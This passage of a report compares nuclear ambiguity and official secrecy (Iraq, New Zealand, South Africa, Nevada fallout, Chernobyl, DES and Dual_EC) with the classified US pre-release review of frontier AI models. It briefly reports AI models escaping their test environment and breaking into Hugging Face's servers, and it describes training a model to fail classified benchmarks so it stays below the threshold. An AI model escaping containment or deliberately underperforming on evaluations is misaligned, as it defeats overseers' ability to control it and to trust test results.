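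The bluff made the Soviet Union look much stronger for about four years, but it did not drive the Western powers out of Berlin. It also gave Americans who wanted more missiles their best argument. The Kennedy administration expanded the US force, so when the bluff ended the Soviet Union faced a rival that was ahead and building fast. Some of that expansion would probably have happened anyway. Gilpatric told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that he and his colleagues had concluded by February or March 1961 that the missile gap favoured the United States. If he remembered the date correctly, the build-up continued after the official reason for it had disappeared.

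### Iraq

Saddam Hussein had chemical weapons in the 1980s and believed they had helped him in his war with Iran. After his defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up such weapons and sent inspectors to check. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003, saying he still had them. According to PBS (2004), Charles Duelfer, who led the search after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Saddam had chosen not to keep weapons of mass destruction in militarily significant amounts after 1991.

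RFE/RL reports that Duelfer found Saddam had kept up a deliberate ambiguity mainly to deter Iran, not to threaten the United States. Many senior Iraqi officers did not know until late 2002 whether Iraq had the weapons. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the American response. Duelfer later said that pride had also played a part and that Washington could easily misread what Saddam was doing (Associated Press, reprinted in Prairie Pundit, 2005, *Saddam's deterrence backfired*).

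Because Iraq's government had hidden weapons before and was obstructing inspectors again, American officials concluded that it still had something to hide. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, suspicion that a small state has a weapon protects it from an opportunist but not from a power that fears the weapon will reach terrorists. Many in Washington feared this after the attacks of September 2001. Ambiguity meant to deter Iran therefore helped bring about an invasion by the United States, and Saddam lost his government and his life. Iran did not invade Iraq between 1991 and 2003, but nobody has shown that it would have if it had known the truth.

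Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, doubts that the Iraqi leadership was following such a clear plan. Admitting more about past weapons made the UN less likely to lift its economic sanctions, because each admission exposed an earlier lie, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. The leadership also had trouble getting subordinates to do what it wanted. To outsiders, a government in this position looks much like one that is deliberately creating doubt.

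The evidence does not settle whether Saddam was deliberately ambiguous about his weapons programmes. Duelfer's inspectors found no written plan for reviving them, but the regime avoided keeping written records. The case for deliberate ambiguity rests heavily on what prisoners said after the war, when they had reasons to present a disaster as the result of a strategy. The ambiguity had a named audience, and Saddam could have cooperated more fully with the inspectors, but the documentary evidence that he chose ambiguity instead is weak.

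### The US Navy and New Zealand

During the Cold War the US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that any ship carried nuclear weapons. Officially, this was to keep the Soviet Union guessing. It also helped allied governments whose voters disliked nuclear weapons, because they could welcome a ship without learning what was on it. Japan's government had promised its citizens that it would not allow nuclear weapons into the country. The Nautilus Institute's *Japan Under the US Nuclear Umbrella* (2015) presents declassified American documents that often refer to nuclear operations through Japanese harbours. In 1972 the State Department recommended removing the nuclear weapons from the aircraft carrier *Midway* before it moved to a Japanese base. Japanese governments went on denying that any such weapons had entered, and the Navy's silence misled the voters of an allied country.

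New Zealand refused to accept this ambiguity. David Lange's Labour government, elected in July 1984, would admit a ship only if its government confirmed that it was neither nuclear-armed nor nuclear-powered. The United States decided to test the ban with a destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*, according to the Wilson Center's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985*. Washington would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons, and New Zealand turned it away on 4 February 1985.

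Even if the *Buchanan* carried nothing nuclear, saying so would have made silence about other ships more revealing, and other countries could have demanded the same answer. In a 1985 dossier quoted in Newshub's *CIA documents* (2017), American officials called New Zealand's position a "direct challenge" to the policy. They feared it would encourage Moscow to divide America's allies and wait for anti-nuclear movements to succeed, instead of negotiating. An Australian quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear-free New Zealand after Panetta comes calling* says the Americans were less worried about New Zealand than about Australia and, above all, Japan.

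The United States punished New Zealand by suspending joint training and cutting back military ties. This may have worked as a warning to other allies, since Australia and Japan did not adopt the same rule. But the punishment did not change New Zealand's policy, which both main parties came to support. The sanctions lasted more than 25 years, according to ADST, which collects the oral histories of American diplomats. US warships stayed away until 2016, when Washington agreed to send one for the New Zealand navy's anniversary (Stars and Stripes, 2016).

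The United States had taken nuclear weapons off its surface ships in the early 1990s, so the rule protected very little for most of this time. The Federation of American Scientists' *In Warming US-NZ Relations, Outdated Nuclear Policy Remains Unnecessary Irritant* describes the rule as a leftover.

### South Africa

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and started a seventh. While it had them, the government neither confirmed nor denied their existence. Officials later described a plan to reveal the weapons privately to Western governments if the country came under serious military threat, hoping those governments would step in to help. The threat never came, so nobody knows whether the plan would have worked. The government dismantled the devices and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in July 1991 without mentioning them. The treaty did not require it to declare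 past weapons, and the head of the state's atomic energy corporation later said the government feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament what South Africa had built and destroyed.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with the treaty, was already at work. Under its agreement with the agency, South Africa had to list all its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors can test whether such a list is correct by visiting each site and measuring what is there. Testing whether it is complete is harder, because they have to look for things nobody has told them about. The agency's member states had asked it to check completeness in 1991, the Belfer Center notes, because of long-standing claims that South Africa had a weapons programme.

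The inspectors reconstructed how much material South Africa could have made. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) describes how they compared operating and accounting records from the time with the quantity and composition of the uranium they found. Suppose the records implied that a plant had produced 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and the country could show only 370. The missing 30 might be waste or measurement error, or it might be enough for a bomb, and inspectors would have to keep asking until they could explain it. A large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal had made them suspect a weapons programme before de Klerk disclosed it.

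After his announcement, the agency added nuclear weapons specialists to the team. South Africa had destroyed many of the programme's records, but it gave the inspectors thousands of surviving pages. In August 1994, according to South African History Online, the IAEA said it had verified the dismantlement of the six weapons and the unfinished seventh. It also said it had no indication that anything remained, which is weaker than proof that nothing did.

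Both South Africa and Iraq said they had destroyed their weapons in secret, and both had gaps in their records. South Africa's claim was believable largely because it let inspectors follow up their doubts and because its leaders had decided they no longer wanted the weapons. It also had less to fear from being known to be unarmed than Iraq did, since Saddam Hussein thought Iran was waiting to find out whether Iraq still had weapons. But because South Africa stayed silent for two years, inspectors began by checking a declaration that left out the most important part of the history. A participant's account published by SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, treats the inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya between 1991 and 2004 as three separate challenges for the International Atomic Energy Agency.

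### Successes that nobody can see

The share of successes among these five cases does not show how often ambiguity works. Historians can study them because a leak, a satellite, an invasion, a confession or a request for old documents broke the secrecy. A government whose ambiguity worked perfectly may still be practising it, and its rivals may never learn that they were wrong. Some failures stay hidden too, because a country that spends heavily against a threat that never existed may never find out that it wasted the money.

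It is also hard to tell whether deterrence worked, because there can be many reasons why an attack did not happen. Most of the documents on Israel's bargain are American, so they show what American officials thought they were agreeing to more clearly than what Israel intended.

A single case can still show that something is possible, though not how often it happens. Iraq shows that a signal meant for one enemy can provoke another, and New Zealand shows that a rule designed to confuse an enemy can damage an alliance.

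### Where the comparison with AI fails

A nuclear arsenal consists of objects made from scarce material. Outsiders can estimate its size from the material, and inspectors can check whether any is unaccounted for, as they did in South Africa. A trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy quickly and cheaply, and deleting one copy doesn't show that the others are gone. Someone who steals a warhead design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, while someone who steals a model needs only enough computers to run it. Training a new frontier model requires large numbers of specialized chips, so inspectors might count those, but they would still know little about where finished models are.

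Nuclear estimates also stay useful for years. *Ageing reactor, six submarines and 50 missiles* (The National, 2026) reports that a November 2026 study put Israel's stockpile at about 90 warheads, the same as in 2021. AI capabilities can change within months, and a developer may make an existing model more capable by giving it better tools. A revelation like Gilpatric's would soon be out of date, so rivals would have to keep renewing their estimates, and a government that wanted to preserve doubt might not need to hide much. Israel also presumably knows how many warheads it has, whereas an AI developer may not know everything its own model can do.

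In the nuclear cases, a government controlled the weapons and could decide what to say about them, but private companies build and own most frontier models. To impress customers and reassure investors, a company may want to advertise an ability that officials would prefer to leave uncertain. Once it releases a model, rivals can buy access and test it, whereas nobody could do that with a Soviet missile. Ambiguity is easier to maintain about an undisclosed model, but then the company may know more than the government does. Nixon and Meir could settle in one private conversation what their governments would say. Two leaders trying to do the same for AI would also need the companies to cooperate.

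## What happened when governments hid technical facts from their own citizens?

Governments have also withheld technical facts while assuring their own citizens that a bomb test, a reactor or a cipher was safe. People relied on these assurances to decide whether to stay indoors, how to run a reactor or how to protect their messages. Evidence that came out years later contradicted several of the assurances, but it also cleared the US National Security Agency of one charge that critics had made for nearly two decades.

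### Fallout from the Nevada tests

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) developed and tested nuclear weapons and was also responsible for protecting the public from the tests. In 1951 it began exploding bombs in the open air in Nevada. On 19 May 1953 it detonated a 32-kiloton device code-named Harry, and the wind shifted and carried the fallout over St. George, Utah, a town of about 4,500 people.

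*Damned Stupid Old Guinea Pigs*, by the historian Katherine Good (2016), describes what Frank Butrico, the AEC's radiation monitor in the town, did that day. At about nine in the morning, his readings reached a dangerous level. Staff at the test site advised him to shower and change his clothes. He did so by noon, and later regretted not passing the advice on. The AEC told residents to stay indoors for a few hours, though accounts of the timing differ. It then instructed Butrico to say that radioactivity was "a little above normal" but not harmful.

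About 11,710 sheep were grazing downwind of the tests that spring. *ContamiNATION* (2024), published by Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power and weapons, reports that 1,420 ewes and 2,970 lambs died by the end of the summer, more than a third of the total. A veterinarian who examined some of the sheep for the government wrote that radiation had at least contributed to the deaths. In January 1954 the AEC announced that radiation had nothing to do with them, and officials blamed malnutrition. When a ranching family sued, Judge A. Sherman Christensen ruled against them in 1956 because the evidence he had indicated that the doses were well within permitted limits.

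Some of the AEC's assurances rested on ignorance. In 1962 Arthur Wolff, a Public Health Service official, admitted that milk from the Cedar City area in May 1953 would have contained about as much radioactive iodine as milk did after the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale in England. He wrote that nobody had measured it because nobody was then looking at what people took into their bodies. Officials also had a reason to play down what they did know. Three days after the Harry test, AEC commissioner Eugene Zuckert warned that, given the public mood, a single mishap could end nuclear testing in the United States. The AEC had already kept secret an earlier experiment in which doctors injected patients with plutonium. The Department of Energy's *The AEC's Reaction* attributes the secrecy to worries about public relations and lawsuits, and says that national security was apparently not the direct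 reason.

Most of the evidence about the sheep came out between 1979 and 1982. The AEC had not reported that it measured radiation in the animals 25 days after the explosion, when the level would have fallen a long way. Harold Knapp, who had worked in the AEC's fallout branch, calculated that the sheep had died mainly because they ate contaminated plants, which irradiated their intestines. A House subcommittee concluded in 1980 that the AEC had knowingly disregarded evidence about the deaths, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb tests*. In 1982 Christensen, the judge from the original trial, ruled that the government had deceived his court. He found that officials had left critical data out of a public summary of radiation experiments on sheep at Hanford, a government site in Washington state. An appeals court overturned his ruling.

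Officials had also been selective about which studies of human illness they published. Joseph Lyon, a University of Utah researcher, told Congress in 1997 that government scientists in the 1960s had studied thyroid cancer and leukaemia in two Utah counties. Officials published the thyroid study, which was flawed and inconclusive, to reassure people. They shelved the leukaemia study, which had found three times the expected number of cases among people under 19. Lyon's team repeated the leukaemia work in the late 1970s without knowing about the earlier study, and found about two and a half times the normal rate. Even if the published study reported its own results accurately, it could mislead readers who didn't know about the other one.

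In *Allen v. United States*, a 1984 case about cancer among people living downwind of nuclear tests, Judge Bruce Jenkins ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had been negligent in failing to warn people, monitor their exposure or tell them how to reduce it. The appeals court reversed this in 1987 because the law gave the AEC discretion over how it ran the tests, not because it found that the AEC's assurances of safety had been true. In 1990 Congress apologized in an act that offered compensation, at first only to people with certain diseases who had lived in certain areas.

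By then the AEC no longer existed. Critics had complained that the agency could not both promote and regulate nuclear power, and the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split it in two. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the safety of civilian reactors, while another agency took over energy research and nuclear weapons. The reform came before the fallout disclosures, so it was not a response to them. It also would not have given the Nevada tests an outside regulator, because the weapons programme stayed with the agency that made the weapons.

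### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during an electrical test. That August, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident by breaking a series of rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers found this account plausible. The agency's 1992 report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7), revised that account after two Soviet committees had described reactor defects that the designers knew about before the accident.

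The most important defect was in the control rods, which operators lower into a reactor to absorb neutrons and slow the chain reaction. In this type of reactor, the RBMK, each rod had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so as the graphite came down and pushed the water out, the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the rest of the rod could slow it. If almost all the rods were fully raised, an emergency shutdown could briefly increase the reactor's power. The reaction also tended to speed up when more cooling water turned to steam. INSAG-7 concludes that lowering the rods was probably a decisive factor in the explosion, though nobody can be certain.

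Engineers discovered the rod effect in late 1983 while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded. In 1984 the chief design organization told every RBMK plant that it planned to let operators fully raise no more than 150 rods, out of 211 in the newer reactors. It never imposed the limit or redesigned the rods, and nobody explained the danger to the operators. They had a rule to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but they thought its purpose was to spread power evenly and did not know that the emergency shutdown depended on it. The computer that calculated this rod equivalent was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation.

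An earlier accident, in 1975, released radioactive material from the first RBMK reactor, near Leningrad. Officials blamed a manufacturing fault in a fuel channel. A government commission later understood that the design was responsible and discussed adding a faster shutdown system, but the people in charge of other RBMKs did not learn the real cause.

INSAG-7 attributes these failures to poor communication and a weak safety culture, and doesn't name secrecy as a cause. Many of the engineers who knew about the rods apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise, so they may have kept quiet because they underestimated the risk. One of the Soviet committees thought that operators who understood the danger might have refused the job of preventing it by counting rods, which is plausible but speculative. INSAG-7 still criticizes the operators for changing the test as they went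 along and running it at far less power than planned. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer and not a neutral witness, objects in Nuclear Engineering International that explaining the defect to the staff would have been a poor substitute for fixing the reactor.

The concealment after the accident was more clearly deliberate. On 3 July 1986, the head of the Soviet investigation told the Politburo that the reactors were potentially dangerous (Savranskaya 2020, *Top Secret Chernobyl*). Five days later, the KGB listed the facts about Chernobyl that officials should classify, in a document published by the Wilson Center. In August, the Soviet government conceded the problem with steam (Los Angeles Times, *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*), but its experts in Vienna left out the problem with the rods.

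Some foreign scientists worked it out anyway. When they tried to reproduce the accident from the data the Soviet experts had supplied, they could not get the power to rise as fast as it had, so they looked for a missing cause and suggested the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect in 1987, at another meeting in Vienna.

The Soviet Union had a conflict of interest like the AEC's. Until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. In 1991 a Soviet committee noted that the public was still very suspicious of these reactors. It blamed the lack of a thorough published explanation of the accident, and said that new promises of safety sounded like earlier ones.

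### A cipher with a secret strength and a short key

The AEC and the Soviet designers withheld evidence of danger. An agency may also withhold evidence that its product is sound, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which kind of evidence it is withholding.

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards asked for a cipher to protect the data of businesses and civilian agencies. IBM submitted a design, and the bureau asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, to evaluate it. The bureau published the cipher in 1975 and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Anyone could read how it worked, but IBM and the NSA would not explain how the designers had chosen its eight central tables, known as S-boxes. Each table replaces six bits of data with four, and a badly chosen table can make a cipher easy to break. The tables had changed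 during development, and critics suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in them.

Critics also objected that the key, the secret number that locks and unlocks a message, was too short. At 56 bits, it had about 72 quadrillion possible values. In 1977, Stanford cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try all of them in about a day. A Senate committee reported the next year that the NSA had convinced IBM a shorter key was enough, but had not tampered with the design. According to an internal NSA history declassified much later, the agency had wanted 48 bits and compromised on 56.

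In 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks for patterns in how the encrypted versions differ, which can reveal the key. DES resisted this attack unusually well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of its designers at IBM, explained that the team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. After talking to the NSA, the team kept their reasons secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

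The critics were therefore wrong about the tables, although the tables gave no special protection against linear cryptanalysis, a different attack that Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993. They were right that the key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours by trying keys one after another on a machine that cost less than $250,000.

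### The suspected back door in Dual_EC_DRBG

The second standard, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), generates the random numbers used to make cipher keys. It came from the NSA, and in June 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the bureau's successor and now the parent agency of CAISI, published it as one of several approved generators.

A random number generator like this keeps a secret number called its state. At each step it uses the state to produce an output, which other people may see, and then to calculate the next state. Anyone who learns the state can predict every later output and use those outputs to work out the keys that protect people's messages.

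Dual EC does this with two fixed values, P and Q. Roughly, it multiplies the state by Q to get the output and by P to get the next state. Suppose these were ordinary numbers, with P equal to 12, Q equal to 4 and a state of 5. The output would be 20 and the next state 60. Because P is three times Q, anyone who saw the 20 could multiply it by 3 and learn the next state.

In the real generator, P and Q are points on a mathematical curve, and nobody knows a practical way to find the number that multiplies Q to give P. But whoever chose the points could have picked this number first and calculated one point from the other, which would give them a back door that nobody else could use. The generator removes 16 bits from each output, so they would have to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

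In August 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed how such a back door would work, but they did not claim that the NSA had built one. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) point out other grounds for suspicion in *Dual EC*. The generator was much slower than the alternatives, and its numbers were less random. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a website by cryptographers who studied the case, adds that the back door in the 2006 version was hard to use if a program mixed extra data into the generator. A change in March 2007 removed this obstacle.

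NIST kept the standard for six more years. In September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had secretly worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. That month NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC, and in April 2014 it proposed removing it from the standard. In July an outside panel of cryptographers and other experts told NIST to hire more cryptographers of its own, so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST published the final standard without Dual EC in June 2015.

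Nobody outside the NSA has shown that it has the multiplier, and the NSA has never admitted to a back door. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, then its research director, called its failure to drop Dual EC after the 2007 warning "regrettable". The practical damage is also uncertain. Project Bullrun notes that the simple version of the attack leaves out many complications, and that some products were much easier to exploit than others.

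People who didn't build such a back door can also use it. Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, used Dual EC in its firewalls with its own value of Q. In December 2015 it announced finding unauthorized code in its software, and researchers discovered that someone had replaced Juniper's Q with a different value. Whoever chose the new value could probably read traffic that the firewalls were supposed to protect.

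The NSA had influenced numbers in both DES and Dual EC that nobody would explain, so critics had much the same reason to be suspicious of each. But once IBM explained how it chose the DES tables, anyone could test them against the attack. A similar explanation would not resolve the suspicion about Dual EC, because the NSA could have published the same two points whether it had kept the multiplier relating them or never calculated it. The NSA could have avoided this problem by generating the points with a public procedure that let nobody choose them.

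### "Neither confirm nor deny" in court

In the early 1970s the CIA tried to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from the floor of the Pacific, using a ship called the *Glomar Explorer* that supposedly belonged to a private company. The National Archives' *"Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Before the Glomar Explorer* calls the effort only partially successful. Newspapers revealed the operation in 1975 and then reported that the CIA had tried to persuade editors not to publish the story. The journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for the CIA's records of those conversations. The agency refused to say whether it had any, on the grounds that the answer was secret.

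Phillippi sued, and the trial judge ruled for the CIA after reading two secret statements from the government. The D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling in *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976). It compared her request to asking for a document that says either "yes, we have records" or "no, we do not". The court accepted that a judge might have to read secret evidence alone to decide whether the CIA could withhold this answer. But because a judge who does so hears no criticism from the other side, it required the CIA to explain itself in public first, in as much detail as possible, and to let Phillippi challenge the explanation.

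The court did not decide whether the CIA was entitled to give what lawyers now call the Glomar response, though people often cite the case as permission for it. Phillippi had conceded that an agency might sometimes need to respond that way, and the dispute was about how the agency had to justify it. According to the D.C. Circuit's later opinion in the same dispute, *Phillippi v. CIA*, the government abandoned that response in May 1977, when the new Carter administration acknowledged the CIA's role. The government continued to withhold many of the details, and in 1981 the court allowed this.

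One of the government's arguments resembles Kissinger's view of Israel's bomb. By 1976, newspaper readers, including Soviet officials, knew what the ship was said to have done. Brent Scowcroft, the president's national security adviser, still told a court that officially acknowledging which agencies were involved could severely damage foreign relations.

Courts have kept this distinction between press reports and official statements. *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013), by the privacy group EPIC, compares two cases. The CIA lost when it refused to say whether it had records on drone strikes, because the court found it had already acknowledged having some. EPIC lost its own case against the NSA because widespread news reports did not count as official acknowledgment.

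Judges usually defer to agencies on classified information. A 2009 Department of Justice guide cites a judge who wrote that courts have "neither the expertise nor the qualifications" to second-guess them. The public can't easily tell how often agencies use the Glomar response, a refusal to confirm or deny that records exist. According to Unredacted's *Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (2014), the government did not count these responses separately, so an unknown share of the 30,727 requests that agencies denied in full in 2013 received one.

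Official silence also left false stories about the *Glomar Explorer* uncorrected. The *Washington Post* reported that the ship had recovered the whole submarine, with its missiles and codes (Bennett, 2024). In a 1981 case, the appeals court wondered whether the ship had a third purpose that was still secret.

### Where trust recovered

Nobody surveyed the same people before and after these disclosures, so the evidence about trust is indirect. It consists mostly of what people said later and which products they were willing to use.

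Cryptographers came to trust the tables in DES, though not its key length. An official inquiry cleared the NSA of tampering in 1978, but many cryptographers remained suspicious until they could test the tables against a published attack. It also helped that the hidden facts reflected well on the designers. If Coppersmith had revealed a weakness, he would have confirmed the suspicion.

After Dual EC, NIST seems to have recovered better than the NSA. In 2016 NIST invited cryptographers around the world to submit ciphers that could withstand quantum computers, and let anyone attack them. In 2022 researchers broke one of the candidates with an ordinary computer. NIST published the first finished standards in 2024, and major browsers now use one of them. Meanwhile, Reuters reported in 2017 that experts from allied countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, were opposing two ciphers the NSA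 wanted to make an international standard, and that some of them mentioned Dual EC.

One explanation is that people could use NIST's new standards without having to trust it much, because they had seen others try to break them. But cryptographers may also have blamed NIST less from the start, since the NSA may have misled it. Still, the suspicion spread beyond one generator. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014) calculated how much effort an attacker would need to rig other standards that depend on similar curves.

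The people of St. George had no comparable way to check what the AEC told them. They could not measure their past exposure, and the government held most of the records and fought them in court for years. People remained distrustful after the tests ended, and came to believe weaker claims as well. In 1954 a Hollywood crew filmed *The Conqueror* near the town, and 91 of its 220 members, including John Wayne, later developed cancer. Many people blamed the fallout. But that is about 41 percent of the crew, and Good notes that 38 to 44 percent of Americans develop cancer at some point in their lives. The comparison is rough because it ignores the crew's ages and habits, but it gives little support to the claim that fallout was to blame. By then the AEC had denied so much that few people believed it, even when its denials were reasonable.

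A federal committee on human radiation experiments concluded that secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more damage than the radiation, according to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995). The committee mainly studied experiments, so its conclusion may not hold for people who lived downwind of nuclear tests.

These cases suggest that trust recovers more easily when outsiders can test new claims themselves, but the cases are few and differ in many other ways. For example, a company can replace a random-number generator it distrusts within weeks, but a family that breathed fallout in 1953 cannot undo the exposure. Only experiments that change one thing at a time could separate the effect of secrecy on trust from the effect of the harm.

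## What is secret about the US review of frontier AI models, and why?

Executive Order 14409 makes the government's tests of frontier models classified. The White House finished the review's framework by 1 August 2026 but did not publish it. Outsiders also don't know how many models the government has reviewed or what it concluded. The government may have reached few conclusions so far.

### What the order says

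President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Section 3, which sets up the review, fills less than a page of the Federal Register. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to prepare the tests and the framework. They had to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, but the order never mentions CAISI.

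Section 3(a) of the order requires "a classified benchmarking process" to measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order does not specify whether the threshold is also classified, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it is.

The agencies are to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". This clause gives neither group a right to see the assessments, and it doesn't mention Congress or the public. It is also unclear who decides what is appropriate. The next sentence leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Senator Ted Budd (2026), in a letter to two White House officials, takes this to include the decision to share results, but it may refer only to the decision about which models are covered.

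Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework and does not describe it as classified. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to the model, and help choose "trusted partners", the organizations that get early access. The government can have the model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to those partners. The public may wait longer because the partners get the model first, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

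Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a compulsory licence or clearance for new models. The order sets no standard that a model must meet and no procedure for officials to follow if they think one is too dangerous. Under the order's terms, a developer could release a model despite the NSA's objections. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warns that the review could miss risks if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

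Officials have good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. Suppose a benchmark asks a model to find 40 flaws in unpublished software. A developer that obtained the tasks could train its model on the answers or, to stay below the threshold, train it to fail. Either way, the score would be a poor guide to how well the model finds flaws in other software. A foreign government might also learn from the tasks which kinds of attack worry the NSA most. The case for secrecy is weaker for the threshold, which officials could describe in general terms without revealing the tasks.

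### The halt at CAISI

CAISI was already testing models before the order, and it was not required to publish its results then either. According to the Congressional Research Service, agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI's parent agency, NIST, access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the testing. CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations. Budd's letter cites two that it published, in September 2025 and May 2026, both of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The letter is not a complete list, and NIST's website also mentions joint work with UK AISI, so the exact number published is uncertain, but it is probably a small share of the total.

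On 9 June *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Journal* linked the instruction to fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Those models included Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had at first released only to selected organizations. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In response, a White House spokeswoman said that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but she did not address the report.

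Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. He supported a role for the NSA and agreed that the government should protect critical infrastructure, but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that outside researchers benefit from the findings, and that the reports on DeepSeek helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Both reports, however, concerned a foreign competitor. If the government published only such reports, Americans would learn little about the American models they use.

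In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had stopped publishing its research. The center does not seem to have started publishing its model reviews again. It has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director. Two former officials told AP that staff were recently asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear this could lead the center to change or mute its findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence.

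The center still publishes general advice. On 16 October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten practices for handling AI agents that take significant actions without instruction, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The halt therefore seems to cover only what the center learns about particular models.

### A framework that only some companies have seen

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete but would not say what was in it. The official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft. The official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies, but a source told Fortune that only a handful were in the room when officials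 discussed the framework.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the discussions. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". It leaves out open models, which developers release for others to download and run. During the review, the covered model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

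The leaked definition refers to national security risks in general, while the order bases coverage on a cyber benchmark. The classified threshold may make the definition precise, or officials may have wide freedom to decide which models it covers. Someone would need to see both the definition and the threshold to find out.

Smaller developers and those that release open models fear that the framework will entrench closed models that appear to have government approval, Fortune reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Because the framework leaves out open models, their developers avoid the review but can't advertise having gone through it.

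The White House had still not published the framework in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the administration nor the companies had to release the results or say who had taken part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, voluntarily disclosed that his company had submitted its new model, Astra, and called the process "productive". A company can therefore take credit for a review without outsiders learning what the reviewers found. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, urged the White House to publish the framework. Tim Harper of the center said the public had a right to know how the government interpreted the law.

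### The lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that says it works to stop American democracy from becoming more authoritarian, asked four agencies for records of the review, including the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the review. It sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says the group wants only the unclassified rules around the benchmarks and thresholds, not the classified benchmarks and thresholds themselves. It argues that Congress cannot properly oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that companies left out of the programme cannot find out why.

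The complaint also cites a July incident in which AI models under test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and outside evaluators had published detailed reports on it by 26 August. But the people working to prevent another one could not tell whether the government's review tests for that kind of failure.

In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. The government answered on 30 October with a letter and an index, which describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. Protect Democracy posted both. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes them. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. It cited four of the exemptions in the Freedom of Information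 Act:

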